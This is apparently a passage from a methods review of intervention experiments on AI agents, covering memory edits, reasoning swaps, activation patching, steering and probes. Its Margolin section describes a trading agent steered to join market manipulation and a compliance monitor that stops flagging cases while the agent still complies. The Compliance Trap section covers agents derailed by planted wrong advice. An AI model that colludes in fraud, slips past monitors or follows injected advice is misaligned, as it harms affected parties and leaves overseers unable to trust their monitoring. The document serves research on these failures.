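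An experimenter can run a restored agent with one version of the notes and the files it opened under the other. A medical researcher can't do the equivalent, which would be to observe a patient who takes a drug but keeps the blood pressure they would have had without it. The agent's mixed combinations may be unnatural, though. Its transcript usually contains its own requests for the files, so an agent with the new notes and the old files also has a record of requests it might never have made. If the agent opens different files from run to run, the experimenter should save a batch of file sets for each version of the notes, because one set may not be typical.

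The direct effect can also be much harder to detect than the total effect. For this one request, about 40 fresh runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the total effect of 0.30, but it would take about 1,500 per condition to have the same chance of detecting the direct effect of 0.05.

### Sending one error along two routes

In a conversation, the past can also affect later decisions through the user's next question. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong day for a dental appointment. The software may store the wrong day, and the user may ask a follow-up question that assumes it is right. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in simulated 15-turn conversations.

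At the third turn, the researchers prepared a correct and a wrong version of the assistant's reply, differing in a single fact. In each of four runs, they gave one version to the memory writer and one to the model playing the user, so that the error entered memory only, the next question only, both, or neither. Each run then continued independently for 12 turns.

The calculation is the same as for the refund request. The total effect is the difference between the run with both errors and the run with neither, and each route's effect compares the run with only that route's error to the same baseline. The interaction was mostly negative or close to zero, whereas in the refund example it was positive. Xiao and colleagues suggest that one route was often enough to produce the error, so the other added little.

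One turn later, the error raised the rate of wrong statements in ordinary replies by 58 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 for OLMo3-7B. After twelve turns, the effect had fallen to 4 and 7 points, perhaps partly because the conversation had moved on to other subjects. All four runs therefore also answered one direct question about the fact at each turn. On this question, the first-turn effects were 94 and 77 points, and the memory route contributed more than the question route.

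The researchers kept only conversations in which the wrong reply put the error into memory and the correct reply did not. This left 125 of 144 conversations for Qwen and 120 of 144 for OLMo. The selection favours the memory route, but only moderately. If that route had no effect in any of the excluded conversations, including them would lower its average effect by 13% for Qwen and 17% for OLMo.

The two routes describe only where the error entered. A wrong memory can lead to a wrong answer, which can prompt the user to ask a misleading question that the memory writer then stores. The effect of the memory route includes all of these later steps. To isolate the stored error's own effect, the researchers would have had to keep the user's later questions the same.

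They also tried to repair the damage three turns after the error, using Qwen. The table shows the average increase in wrong answers to the direct question compared with the run with no error.

| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Correct the conversation, keep the wrong memory | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Correct the memory, keep the wrong conversation | 0.053 | 70.2% |
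| Correct both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Correcting both replaces everything the run carries forward, so a result near zero mainly confirms that the restoration worked. The middle rows are more informative because they show that part of a bad record's effect can remain in the conversation after the record is deleted.

How long an error lasts also depends on the memory writer. In the main experiment, the memory writer revised a running record after every turn, and the error gradually disappeared from it. In another version, the software stored every exchange as a separate entry, and the error stayed in memory throughout.

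One model, Qwen2.5-32B, played the user, wrote the paired replies and judged the answers. A second judge, GLM-5.2, re-evaluated all 35,280 outcomes and agreed with Qwen2.5-32B on 91.9%. GLM-5.2 found fewer errors overall, but the direction of every total effect stayed the same.

### How far false market data acts through memory

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the evidence changes first and may then corrupt the memory. On seven models, they replayed recorded 23-step conversations between a financial adviser and each of 10 users. They ran each conversation once with correct market data and once with false data that made safe stocks look risky and risky ones look safe. At every step, the model recommended three to five stocks and updated a short memory of the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and latest recommendations.

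The design blocks some of the routes by which an effect could pass through later evidence and later decisions. The agent began each step with a fresh context, so only the memory carried over from one step to the next. The users' messages came from the recordings, so no user could react to bad advice.

The agents recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the user in 65% to 93% of steps with false data, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 78% with correct data. A standard score for ranking quality hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. *Drift*, a score that combines differences in the choice and order of recommended stocks between the two runs, averaged between 0.27 and 0.67.

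False data can affect a recommendation immediately, through what Wu and colleagues call the information channel. It can also alter the memory and affect later recommendations, through the memory channel. To separate the channels, they looked at steps where the memories in the two runs happened to be equal, so any drift there must come from something other than memory. For the commercial models, drift on these steps was at least 98% of the overall average, which suggests that memory contributed almost nothing to the drift.

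That conclusion relies on the selected steps being typical. Suppose an agent handles 80 easy requests, where false data changes neither its memory nor its advice. It also handles 20 hard ones, where false data changes the memory and would change the advice even with the correct memory restored. On the 80 steps with equal memories, the information channel appears to have no effect, although it would change the advice on all 20 of the others. Selecting steps this way can also overstate the channel's effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the memory-equal steps may not be a random sample, and call their split a diagnostic rather than a causal identification.

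Chance variation also biases the ratio of drift on memory-equal steps to overall drift. When the researchers repeated the sessions with correct data, the models they reached through an outside provider showed drift of 0.174 to 0.230 between identical runs. This inflates both drift figures, which pushes the ratio towards 100%. For example, if the real drift were 0.10 on memory-equal steps and 0.18 overall, the ratio would be 56%. If chance added 0.20 to both, it would be 79%.

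The researchers also infer from Claude Sonnet 4.6's memory drift of only 17% that most unsuitable recommendations occurred with identical memories. But that figure is an average over three memory fields, and it would also be about 17% if one field differed completely in half of the steps and the others never differed. The figure also leaves out the latest recommendations, which the agent could read in its memory.

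A separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested the channels one at a time. Drift was 0.384 with both channels active, 0.314 with only the information channel and 0.186 with only the memory channel. The two single-channel figures add up to 0.500, more than the drift with both active, so they can't be shares of it. The memory-only figure falls within the range for identical repeats. The experiment is reasonable evidence that false data acts mainly immediately, but it can't distinguish a small memory effect from none.

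Even a clear memory effect would be hard to interpret, because the market-data tool sorts stocks by how well they match the risk tolerance in memory. If false data changes the stored tolerance from low to high, the agent receives its next list in a different order. Part of the memory effect therefore comes through later evidence. To remove that part, an experimenter would save the sorted lists and give the agent each one twice, once with the low tolerance in memory and once with the high, as with the files at the refund desk.

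### Whether an agent follows bad advice and corrects itself

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) followed the effect of a memory through a whole task. They asked whether it changes an action ("entry"), whether the change persists ("propagation") and whether the agent gets back on course ("recovery"). Their agents worked on websites and had a short passage of advice in their context. The advice was helpful, plausible but wrong, or about a different task on the same site. In a task that involved adding a product review, for example, the wrong advice was to start from the account dashboard and avoid the product page.

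The researchers kept the text of the advice the same and varied when the agent saw it: only at the first step, at every step, or from the third step on. On 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, wrong advice at every step lowered the success rate of all five models. The largest drop was 20.8 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-27B. For that model, showing the advice at every step did significantly more harm than showing it only at the first.

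Chen and colleagues take this extra harm as a sign of propagation, but it could also arise because an agent that sees the advice at every step has many chances to follow it for the first time. The first-step condition is a better test of whether an early mistake affects later decisions, because after that step the advice can influence the agent only through the changed page and the agent's record of its own actions.

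The effects measured on the 77 tasks are also exaggerated, because the researchers chose tasks where early advice had changed the outcome for one of two Qwen models. They therefore built MemTrapBench, 231 tasks that each contain a tempting wrong route. The table shows success rates on those tasks.

| Model | No advice | Wrong advice at every step | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 1.3% | 88% |
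| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 1.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 1.3% | 94% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | 6.9% | 79% |

Advice about a different task changed success by less than 3 points, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect of the wrong advice. The "compliance trap" in the title refers to models following wrong advice about equally often, with stronger models losing more. On WebArena, agents followed the advice in their first action in 63% to 72% of tasks, as judged by a model. In the table, all the models lost most of their successes. The stronger models started with more successes, which can explain their larger losses without any special weakness.

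The advice takes effect at different times in the two sets of tasks. On MemTrapBench, the three open-weight models adopted the wrong advice in their first action in only 0.4% to 7.8% of runs. Chen and colleagues explain that this advice described a strategy, which the agent could use only after reaching the relevant page. An audit limited to the first decision would have found almost no effect, even though the advice later ruined nearly every run.

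Recovery is hard to measure because an agent can return to the actions it would have taken without wrong advice and still fail. On MemTrapBench, 45% to 61% of the open-weight models' runs with wrong advice later returned to actions like those in the run without advice, but only 1.3% succeeded. The researchers suggest that agents often can't undo an early mistake, such as submitting the wrong form. A simpler reason is that the runs without advice failed more than three quarters of the time, so agents often returned to actions that led to failure even without the wrong advice.

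### Whether undoing a change restores the old behaviour

Correcting an agent's instructions may not undo the effects of the old ones if the agent stored memories while they were in force. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with a GPT-4.1 mini agent and its self-description, a text about the agent's character that the software loads into every interaction. The original text described a careful agent that is open about uncertainty, and the edited version described a decisive one that gives few caveats.

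With the edited description in place, the agent received five messages from users and decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored the answers to five workplace questions from 1 to 7, with higher scores for answers closer to the edited description.

| Self-description | Memories | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
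| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The memories clearly made a difference, but the experiment does not show that they passed on the effect of the edit, because the users' messages themselves asked for speed. One said "our team hates long analysis", and an agent with the original description might have stored the same request and followed it later.

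The experiment lacks a control agent that receives the same messages but keeps its original description. If that agent also scored about 5.4 afterwards, the users' requests would explain the result. If it scored about 2, the edit must have changed what the edited agent stored. Tallam presents the experiment as a preliminary proof of concept, with one model family, a small set of tasks and a model as judge.

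A follow-up used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each. It replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far each answer's meaning was from the original agent's answer. By this measure, the restored agents kept on average 78% and 80% of the change. Tallam warns that any change to the context might produce differences of this size, and that the follow-up can't distinguish such differences from a lasting effect of the edit.

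The memory was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers that did not depend on the edit, and the models keep nothing between calls. A restored agent therefore received the original text plus the 50 items, exactly as it would have if nobody had ever edited its description. Its answers can show the effect of adding those items, but they can't show that anything survived from the edit.

The follow-up also lacks a measure of chance variation, because the original agent's distance from itself is zero by definition. Tallam plans a larger study with one condition that clears the memory and another that replaces it with neutral text of the same length. These conditions would help show whether the content of the memory matters. But to test whether an edit leaves a lasting trace, one agent has to build its memory while the edit is in force, and a matching agent has to build its memory without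 the edit.

### When to freeze a decision and when to let the run continue

An experimenter should freeze one decision to learn how a model weighs its memory against given evidence, or which record changed a verdict. They should let the run continue to learn what users will experience, or whether the agent notices and corrects a mistake. They need both methods, along with the mixed combinations, to measure how much of the final effect comes from the agent gathering different evidence. In the robot audit, the first movement and the completed run also sometimes led to different conclusions about the same policy.

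Once two runs diverge, their later steps no longer show the effect of memory with the evidence held fixed, because the agents may have read different files. Suppose the agent with the old notes opens the receipt and then the update history, while the agent with the new notes opens them in the opposite order. A step-by-step comparison counts two disagreements, although both agents have read the same files by the end of the second step. At the third step both approve the refund, and the comparison counts an agreement. It would also count an agreement if one agent had skipped the update history and still approved the refund at that step, even though the two agents would have decided on different evidence.

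Comparing only the later steps where the evidence happens to match doesn't solve the problem, because memory helped determine which steps those are. The experimenter can instead compare results that mean the same thing in every run, such as the final verdict or whether the agent completed the task. They can also ask the agent the same question in every run, as Xiao and colleagues did, preferably using a disposable copy of the agent so that the question doesn't enter the original's memory.

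To measure a direct effect late in a run, the experimenter has to create a new decision point there, for example by restoring copies of the run at the fifth step and changing only the memory in some of them. The result applies to the situation that run had reached, so the experimenter should repeat the test from runs that began with each version of the memory.

Long runs also need their own repeats, because a chance difference in wording can lead two runs with the same memory to open different files, and each later step can make the runs differ more.

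## Intervening on written reasoning and on activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every model computes activations as it processes a prompt. Both can carry information from an agent's history into its decision, but an experimenter can't change either one by editing a notes file. Changing the reasoning requires writing text into the space where the model normally reasons. Changing activations requires running the model on a computer the experimenter controls, with software that can overwrite them partway through the computation. Many commercial services don't allow either kind of change.

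### Whether the past persists outside the text

*Position* (2025) describes the language model inside an agent as stateless, because only the text in each new prompt carries earlier exchanges forward. The software may save activations to avoid recomputing them, but processing the same text again would give the same numbers, apart from rounding. A plan the agent wrote at the start can therefore affect its tenth action only if the prompt still contains the plan or something the plan influenced. The exception is a system that deletes old text but keeps activations computed while that text was present.

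*Plans Don't Persist* (2026) reported experimental evidence that agents do not carry their plans forward as persistent state. The revised version, *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), describes the same test but claims less.

Their test, *replay pairing*, uses agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. Before an agent's second action, a message asks it for a step-by-step plan, and the plan stays in the transcript. The researchers then give the model the same thoughts, actions and observations without the request and the plan. At each action, they compare the activations at the last token of the two prompts:

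distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. With Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. Before the plan, when the two prompts were identical, it was practically zero.

Mehta and Datta's result does not show that the model forgot its plan within one step, and they accept that it does not show that the model erased the plan. A test of forgetting would need to show the model a plan and later take it away, and no condition does this. Also, from the second action onwards, both transcripts include a thought and an action that the agent wrote with the plan in view, so parts of the plan can reach the "plan-free" transcript through them.

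The revised version also withdraws two other results. The original reported a 12.4-fold fall on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, but the software had put the plan back into the plan-free transcript before the second measurement. The original also reported recovering 163% of the signal by removing a reasoning model's earlier reasoning from only the plan-free transcript. That edit made the two transcripts differ before the plan existed, so it created some of the difference itself. A fair comparison requires removing the reasoning from both transcripts.

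The pattern may not hold for other models either. In a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, the distance grew over time, to about 0.13.

A distance between activations is also weak evidence about behaviour. In a separate test, agents succeeded in 56.7% of runs with their full history, and in 22.0% when the software kept only the instructions and the four most recent messages. When it also kept the plan, they succeeded in 20.7%. The shortened histories also lacked earlier observations and actions, so the drop from 56.7% does not show that agents needed the plan.

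### Exchanging reasoning between two histories

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) intervened on an agent's reasoning. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. Background events sometimes toggle a file's lock. The agent sees which file changed but not whether it is now locked, though it can always work out the current locks from the transcript.

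The researchers exchanged reasoning in four steps:

1. They took a saved transcript and made a copy that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start.
2. They had the model reason separately about each version.
3. They inserted the reasoning from one version into the other, directly before the answer.
4. They had the model write only its next command, at temperature zero.

The table shows how often the model then tried to move the file, for pairs in which its lock never changed after the start.

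| File in the transcript | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B, 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked version | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked version | 45 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Locked version | At most 2 | At most 2 |

The models followed the inserted reasoning even when the transcript showed that the file was locked. In other pairs, the file's lock had switched once, so the models had to work out its current state. Qwen3-8B again followed the inserted reasoning, and tried to move the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs after a swap, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B in these pairs, because its own reasoning seldom led it to move the file even when that was safe.

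Extra text alone does not explain the effect. On 400 other saved prompts, Mouseli and Moayedi measured what share of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file. The share was 49% without reasoning, 47% with a row of dots as long as the reasoning, and 6% with the model's own reasoning. With reasoning from an unrelated episode it was 82%, but that figure is based on only 28 attempts.

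A simpler explanation for the swap result is that reasoning often ends by stating what to do next, so inserting it may supply the answer, as the action codes did in Jia's experiments. To investigate, the researchers changed only the statements about the file's lock. This changed whether the model moved the file in just one pair. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked, but its conclusion was still "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent did not move the file.

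The action therefore seems to follow the conclusion of the reasoning more than the facts listed in it. The facts still matter before the model reasons. Changing the lock at that point raised Qwen3-8B's number of moves from 0 to 45.

### Old reasoning as a form of memory

*Computation, Not Memory* takes its title from a comparison between reasoning afresh and keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts in full episodes involved a locked file. The figure was 1.9% when the model reasoned before each command but could not see its earlier reasoning, and 1.4% when it could. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding figures were 15.2%, 4.8% and 3.4%.

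Keeping the reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. The transcript always contained every event, so old reasoning may help more when an agent's software deletes or summarises earlier observations.

Old notes can also cause errors. The researchers selected 75 cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced that its lock had switched. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 10 cases when its notes were absent and in 31 when they were present. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. In most of these cases, the file's lock had already switched at least once before. Numbering the announcements roughly halved the errors when the model reasoned.

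### Changing a single step

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) changed one step of the reasoning instead of replacing all of it. An agent based on GPT-4o first answered a question in several steps. Khanzadeh then replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, and had the agent write the remaining steps and a new answer. Another model judged how similar the two answers were.

The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general knowledge cases, 96% of scientific ones and 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the new first step denied that humans cause climate change, but the final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh concludes that in factual domains the written reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the model answers from what it learned in training.

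The experiment does not establish this because, as Khanzadeh reports, in a later step the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original answer. In those cases, the written correction may have produced the answer. The experiment therefore measures a total effect. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter would keep the later steps as they were and regenerate only the answer.

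The type of question also matters. A model can answer a question about climate change from its training, but it cannot know from training whether a particular log file is locked. This difference may be why the file agents followed the inserted reasoning and the GPT-4o agent usually did not, although the two studies also used different models and edits.

Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but discusses an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning. The reported rates for the three subjects cannot all come from those 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92% requires at least 12, which makes at least 35 for two subjects alone.

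### Copying activations from one run to another

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves these numbers at a chosen layer for a chosen group of tokens. They then run the model on a second prompt, overwrite the numbers at the same layer and token positions with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run. If the output moves towards the output for the first prompt, the copied numbers contain information that affects the output.

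Mouseli and Moayedi patched pairs of transcripts that differed in one lock. They ran the model on the unlocked version, copied in activations from the locked version, and calculated

recovered fraction = (patched output − unlocked output) / (locked output − unlocked output)

The output here is the log-probability of the command to move the file. Suppose it is −8 with the file unlocked and −16 with the file locked. If patching gives −12, it has recovered half the difference. This fraction is unreliable when the two original outputs are close, because it is calculated by dividing by the difference between them, which is close to zero.

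Copying activations from the earlier transcript recovered up to 57% of the difference for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers also asked each model directly whether the file was locked. In the middle layers, most of the effect on that answer came from the tokens of the question. The models' statements about the lock and their choice of command therefore depended on different parts of the computation. These tests covered only commands and answers that the models gave without reasoning first.

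The recovered fraction can be high even when the model uses incorrect information. In some pairs where the lock had switched, both the answer and the command followed the outdated value, and patching the earlier transcript recovered 81% and 86% of the difference in the command.

### Adding a direction

*Steering* changes activations by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, while the model runs:

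new activations = original activations + strength × direction

Experimenters often obtain a direction in activation space by subtracting the activations in one condition from those in another. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), a working manuscript on an unfinished evaluation, uses this method on Gemma 3 12B in a simulated silver market. The model trades for one bank, and a trader at another bank asks it to help manipulate the price. The model "goes along" if it places an order on the requested side (buy or sell).

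At 36 saved decision points, the model read a four-page list of phrases about loss, such as "We lost everything", just before the request. This raised the probability that the model went along with the request by 20.3 percentage points. Margolin then removed the document and added only its effect on the activations, measured as the difference from the activations with a neutral document. That raised the probability by 9.6 points.

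He compared each injected difference with a random vector of the same size and with the activations from a neutral document. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Document | Effect of reading it | Effect of injecting its difference | Injected effect minus random vector | Injected effect minus neutral document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional loss | +20.3 | +9.6 | +17.5 (p = 0.004) | +8.6 (p = 0.047) |
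| Blame | +13.5 | +13.5 | +11.8 (p = 0.067) | +12.5 (p = 0.103) |
| Emotional gain | +20.5 | +6.3 | +6.6 (p = 0.32) | +5.3 (p = 0.16) |
| Credit | +11.7 | +5.8 | −1.4 (p = 0.78) | +4.8 (p = 0.47) |
| Financial loss | +16.9 | +10.1 | +20.0 (p = 0.004) | +8.8 (p = 0.048) |
| Financial gain | +26.4 | +6.4 | +6.5 (p = 0.37) | +5.0 (p = 0.047) |

For emotional loss, the 17.5-point gap is larger than the effect because the random vectors lowered the probability by about 8 points. The neutral document is the better comparison, since its activations also come from real text. Only the two loss documents beat both controls, and p-values of 0.047 and 0.048 are weak evidence when there are six documents and several layers to choose from.

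The 20.3 points include whatever effect any document has, while the injected difference leaves out the part that a neutral document shares, so 47% is not an exact measure of how much of the effect of reading about loss the activations carried. In a related comparison that averaged over several wordings of the request, a neutral document raised the probability from 26.8% to 31.5%, and the loss document raised it to 45.6%.

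Other tests gave results that a reader would not have predicted from the words alone. When the other trader phrased requests in terms of loss, the agent complied more often. Margolin had specified in advance that adding the corresponding direction would have the same effect. Instead, adding it lowered the probability of complying by 6.4 points relative to random directions, and subtracting it from agents that had read the loss wording raised that probability by 9.2 points.

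The effect also depended on how long the injection lasted. In one test, Margolin injected the difference from one of the four emotional documents during a single direct request to trigger a client's automatic sell order. The agent complied in at least 9 of 10 replies for each document, compared with 1 of 10 with no injection and none with a random vector. But when he injected the loss or blame difference for whole episodes, the agent refused all 60 requests.

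The single request followed a history in which two banks had already shown the agent how the scheme worked. In the long episodes, the agent's refusals accumulated in its transcript and may have encouraged further refusals. Each long-episode condition had only five episodes, so the reversal needs a larger test.

### Why a model may not use information that a probe can find

Experimenters often look for information in a model's activations by training a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict a fact from them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on three open-weight models playing games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the probe predicts how often the opponent plays each. The researchers call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief,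 without claiming that it is a belief in the ordinary sense.

They then used the probe's weights as a steering direction, to make the model act as if its opponent had a different strategy. They also recorded how the model played when the opponent really had that strategy. Steering moved the model's play closer to this recorded play in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a version of poker, the figure for gpt-oss-20B was close to chance. The figure was also close to chance in a word game, where the researchers had a cruder steering direction.

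In about 95% of the two-action games, the best reply to the probe's prediction would have had a higher payoff than the model's own play.

This is weaker evidence of an unused belief than it may seem, because a similar predictor trained directly on the game information in the prompt estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. That strategy is close to a count of past actions, so the payoff result shows that a player who counted those actions and chose the best reply would usually beat the model, but not that the model had worked out the strategy and then ignored it.

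There are several reasons why information that a probe can find may have little effect on a decision:

- **The probe may do part of the work.** The researchers train it on the right answers, so it can combine clues in the activations that the model itself never combines.
- **The model may use a different representation.** Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the probe's direction may be only one component of what the model uses to choose an action. Steering along it would then have a weak effect even if the model relied heavily on the same information.
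- **Something else may outweigh it.** The models in the matrix games favoured the action labelled "A", and this preference followed the letter when the researchers changed the labels.
- **The model may not connect the fact to the rule.** Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B a correct table of every file's lock. The model could then state the locks almost perfectly, but 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file still involved a locked one.

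A decision may therefore still use the information even if weak steering doesn't change it. Strong steering can change a decision that doesn't normally depend on the information, because a large enough push can change an output in many ways. Results from a few runs can also mislead. When Mehta and Datta steered along the direction associated with having a plan, success rose by 8.9 points in the first three sets of runs and fell by 10.0 in the next two.

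### Whether the altered activations would ever occur naturally

The main objection to these experiments is that they may put a model into a state that no real history would produce, so its behaviour might reveal little about how it normally uses its past. The objection is weaker for a reasoning swap because the inserted text is natural, although the model would probably not have written it after that transcript.

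One reply is to copy the replacement activations from a real run, as patching does. Each copied value has then occurred naturally, although its combination with the rest of the second run may not have. This mismatch is small when the two prompts differ in a single fact, and larger when the activations come from an unrelated episode, as it is when an inserted donor history clashes with the evidence.

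Another precaution is to keep the change no larger than one that a real text produces. Margolin's whole-episode injections were twice that size. At four times that size, injecting a random direction made 87% of replies unreadable. Some meaningful directions left the replies readable but removed almost all reasoning about the market, so fluent output does not show that the model is working normally. Even a change of natural size can be in a direction that the model's activations never move in that situation.

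Random vectors help show whether any disturbance would have the same effect, but they are an imperfect control. In one set of tests, they changed the probability of going along by up to 20 percentage points on their own. Two vectors of the same size can also disturb a model very differently. In Gemma, one of the 3,840 numbers at each layer is far larger than the rest, and in half of one set of tests it made up most of the meaningful vector. Random vectors of the same size changed the other numbers about three times as much as the meaningful vector did.

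None of these precautions shows that a real history affects the decision through the altered activations. Measuring the activations afterwards does not show this either. Margolin trained a monitor to detect when the agent was about to comply, then steered the agent towards refusing. After steering, the monitor no longer flagged any of the four emotional conditions, yet the agent still complied in 94% of replies with the loss injection and 96% with the blame injection.

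A more direct check is to change the history itself, measure how the activations change, and inject that difference into a run with the original history. Margolin did this by replacing the agent's earlier chat messages with ones in which it agreed to the scheme. The replacement raised the probability that the agent went along by 14.6 points, but injecting the resulting difference in activations changed that probability by at most 0.7 points. The messages must have acted through activations, because the model has no other way to process text. The injection evidently missed the ones that mattered, perhaps because the model uses its earlier messages at many tokens and layers.

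## What changed and unchanged outputs allow you to conclude

Suppose an audit reports that a refund assistant gave different verdicts after researchers swapped its notes on earlier cases. Readers might conclude anything from "the notes can change a verdict" to "the assistant relies on its memory". The table lists four conclusions, from weakest to strongest, with the further result needed to support each one.

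| Conclusion | Result needed |
|---|---|
| The verdicts are sensitive to the notes | Verdicts differ more between the two sets of notes than between repeated runs with the same set |
| The assistant uses what the notes say | Verdicts follow the changed content, and rewording the notes without changing their meaning has less effect |
| The assistant uses the notes correctly | It makes the warranted choice with each set, and irrelevant notes make no difference |
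| The assistant relies on its notes in general | The same results hold for requests drawn at random from ordinary use |

A system's decisions can change when its memory is edited even if it doesn't use the memory's content. In one of the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, a false colour in memory changed barely more outcomes than the smallest possible numerical edit. A system can also use the content and still decide wrongly. If the refund policy changed last week, an assistant that follows last month's notes is using them but may give the wrong verdict.

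An assistant that "relies" on its notes may need them to decide well, or it may follow them when it has them even though it would decide well without them. Removing the notes tests the first claim, and replacing them with misleading ones tests the second.

### When the output stays the same

An unchanged output shows only that a particular edit did not change a particular output in the runs performed. Memory can still affect the model's decisions, for at least five reasons.

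An output may stay the same because the system holds another copy of what the experimenter changed. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, studied an agent that used predictions for 2,009 compounds to decide which ones needed laboratory tests for a heart risk. Some predictions were wrong because they came from faulty graphics processors. After the agent had read the wrong predictions, giving it a corrected file reversed none of the 39 decisions that the faults had changed. Returning the agent to its state before it read them, and then giving it correct predictions, reversed all 39.

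The agent still had the faulty values in its transcript, its tools' variables or files derived from them. The researchers restored all of these together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered. The 39 decisions also come from only 13 combinations of faulty predictions and task, each run three times. An auditor can search the final prompt and the agent's working files for redundant copies, then change every copy at once.

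The output may stay the same because the case is too easy to reveal the notes' effect. Suppose the notes lower the log-odds of approval, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1. The approval rate falls from 50% to 27% on a close call, but only from 99% to 97% on an easy request. Ten runs of the easy request with these notes would have about a 75% chance of producing no denials. The auditor can repeat the edit on closer calls, or compare the probabilities of the two answers if the model's software reports them.

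The recorded output may be too coarse to show a change. In the compound study, the agent also shortlisted 402 compounds for measurement. Across the faulty sets of predictions, the shortlists had nine replacements, but each swapped one compound labelled as a heart risk for another, so the number of such compounds on the list stayed at 351. Comparing the shortlists compound by compound reveals the replacements.

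The experimenter may also have recorded the output too early. In *Delivered, Not Used*, the study of coding agents, Xu and colleagues examined 714 memory entries that the agent had acted on. For 51.8% of them, the agent first acted on the entry after the step at which it first received it, so a test of its immediate response would have missed the effect. To check for delayed effects, the experimenter can let some runs continue or restore copies of the agent at later steps.

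There may also be too few cases. The highest rate of change that is still compatible with n unchanged cases, at the one-sided 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the output is unchanged in 20 out of 20 independent cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of changed outputs is 14%. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 independent cases, all unchanged. An auditor should calculate this limit before reporting a null result, and should call an effect negligible only if it passes an equivalence test.

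### The same verdict from different evidence

In another experiment, Yi and colleagues found that an agent can reach the same verdict through different steps. The agent checked scientific claims from the SciFact benchmark. It searched for documents, read up to six, cited sentences from them, and decided whether the claim was supported, refuted or impossible to judge. The researchers gave it either correct search scores or scores saved from faulty processors, and ran everything else on fault-free hardware. Search scores are evidence, not memory, but the comparison works the same way.

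The researchers selected 27 pairs of a claim and a set of faulty scores in which the fault changed the top ten search results. They ran each pair in eight batches with two small models. No verdict changed in any completed comparison. But with Qwen3.5-4B, the cited sentences changed in every batch for three pairs. With Gemma 3 4B, both the documents read and the sentences cited changed in every batch for four pairs. Two runs with the correct scores never differed from each other.

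One claim was about the protein FoxO3a and the death of neurons. With correct scores, Gemma cited a sentence about autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts. With faulty scores, it cited a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes. Neither sentence supports the claim, yet Gemma gave the correct verdict, "supported", both times. Someone who checked only the verdicts would have seen the same correct answer twice.

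The stable verdicts don't mean that the models ignored what they read. In a test with an earlier prompt, hiding the documents' titles and abstracts changed the verdict in 57 of 81 comparisons for Qwen and 28 of 40 for Gemma. With the same prompt, faulty scores changed Gemma's verdict on the FoxO3a claim in six comparisons in which it had read and cited the same material. These verdict changes disappeared when the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, so the wording of the instructions can affect which outputs change.

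For a different claim, the apparent effect was no larger than chance variation. The documents the agent read changed in only one of the eight batches, so runs with faulty scores differed from runs with correct scores in 1/8 of comparisons. But the one unusual run with faulty scores also differed from the other seven, so runs with faulty scores disagreed with each other in 7 of 28 possible pairs, or 1/4. Runs with correct scores never disagreed with each other. The average disagreement within conditions was therefore (1/4 + 0) / 2 = 1/8, and subtracting this from the 1/8 disagreement between conditions leaves an effect of zero.

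The researchers also ran Qwen on cases they had not selected for changed search results. The table shows how many of the 382 completed comparisons differed.

| Output | Faulty versus correct scores | Two runs with correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 3 | 4 |
| Sentences cited | 5 | 8 |
| Verdict | 2 | 2 |

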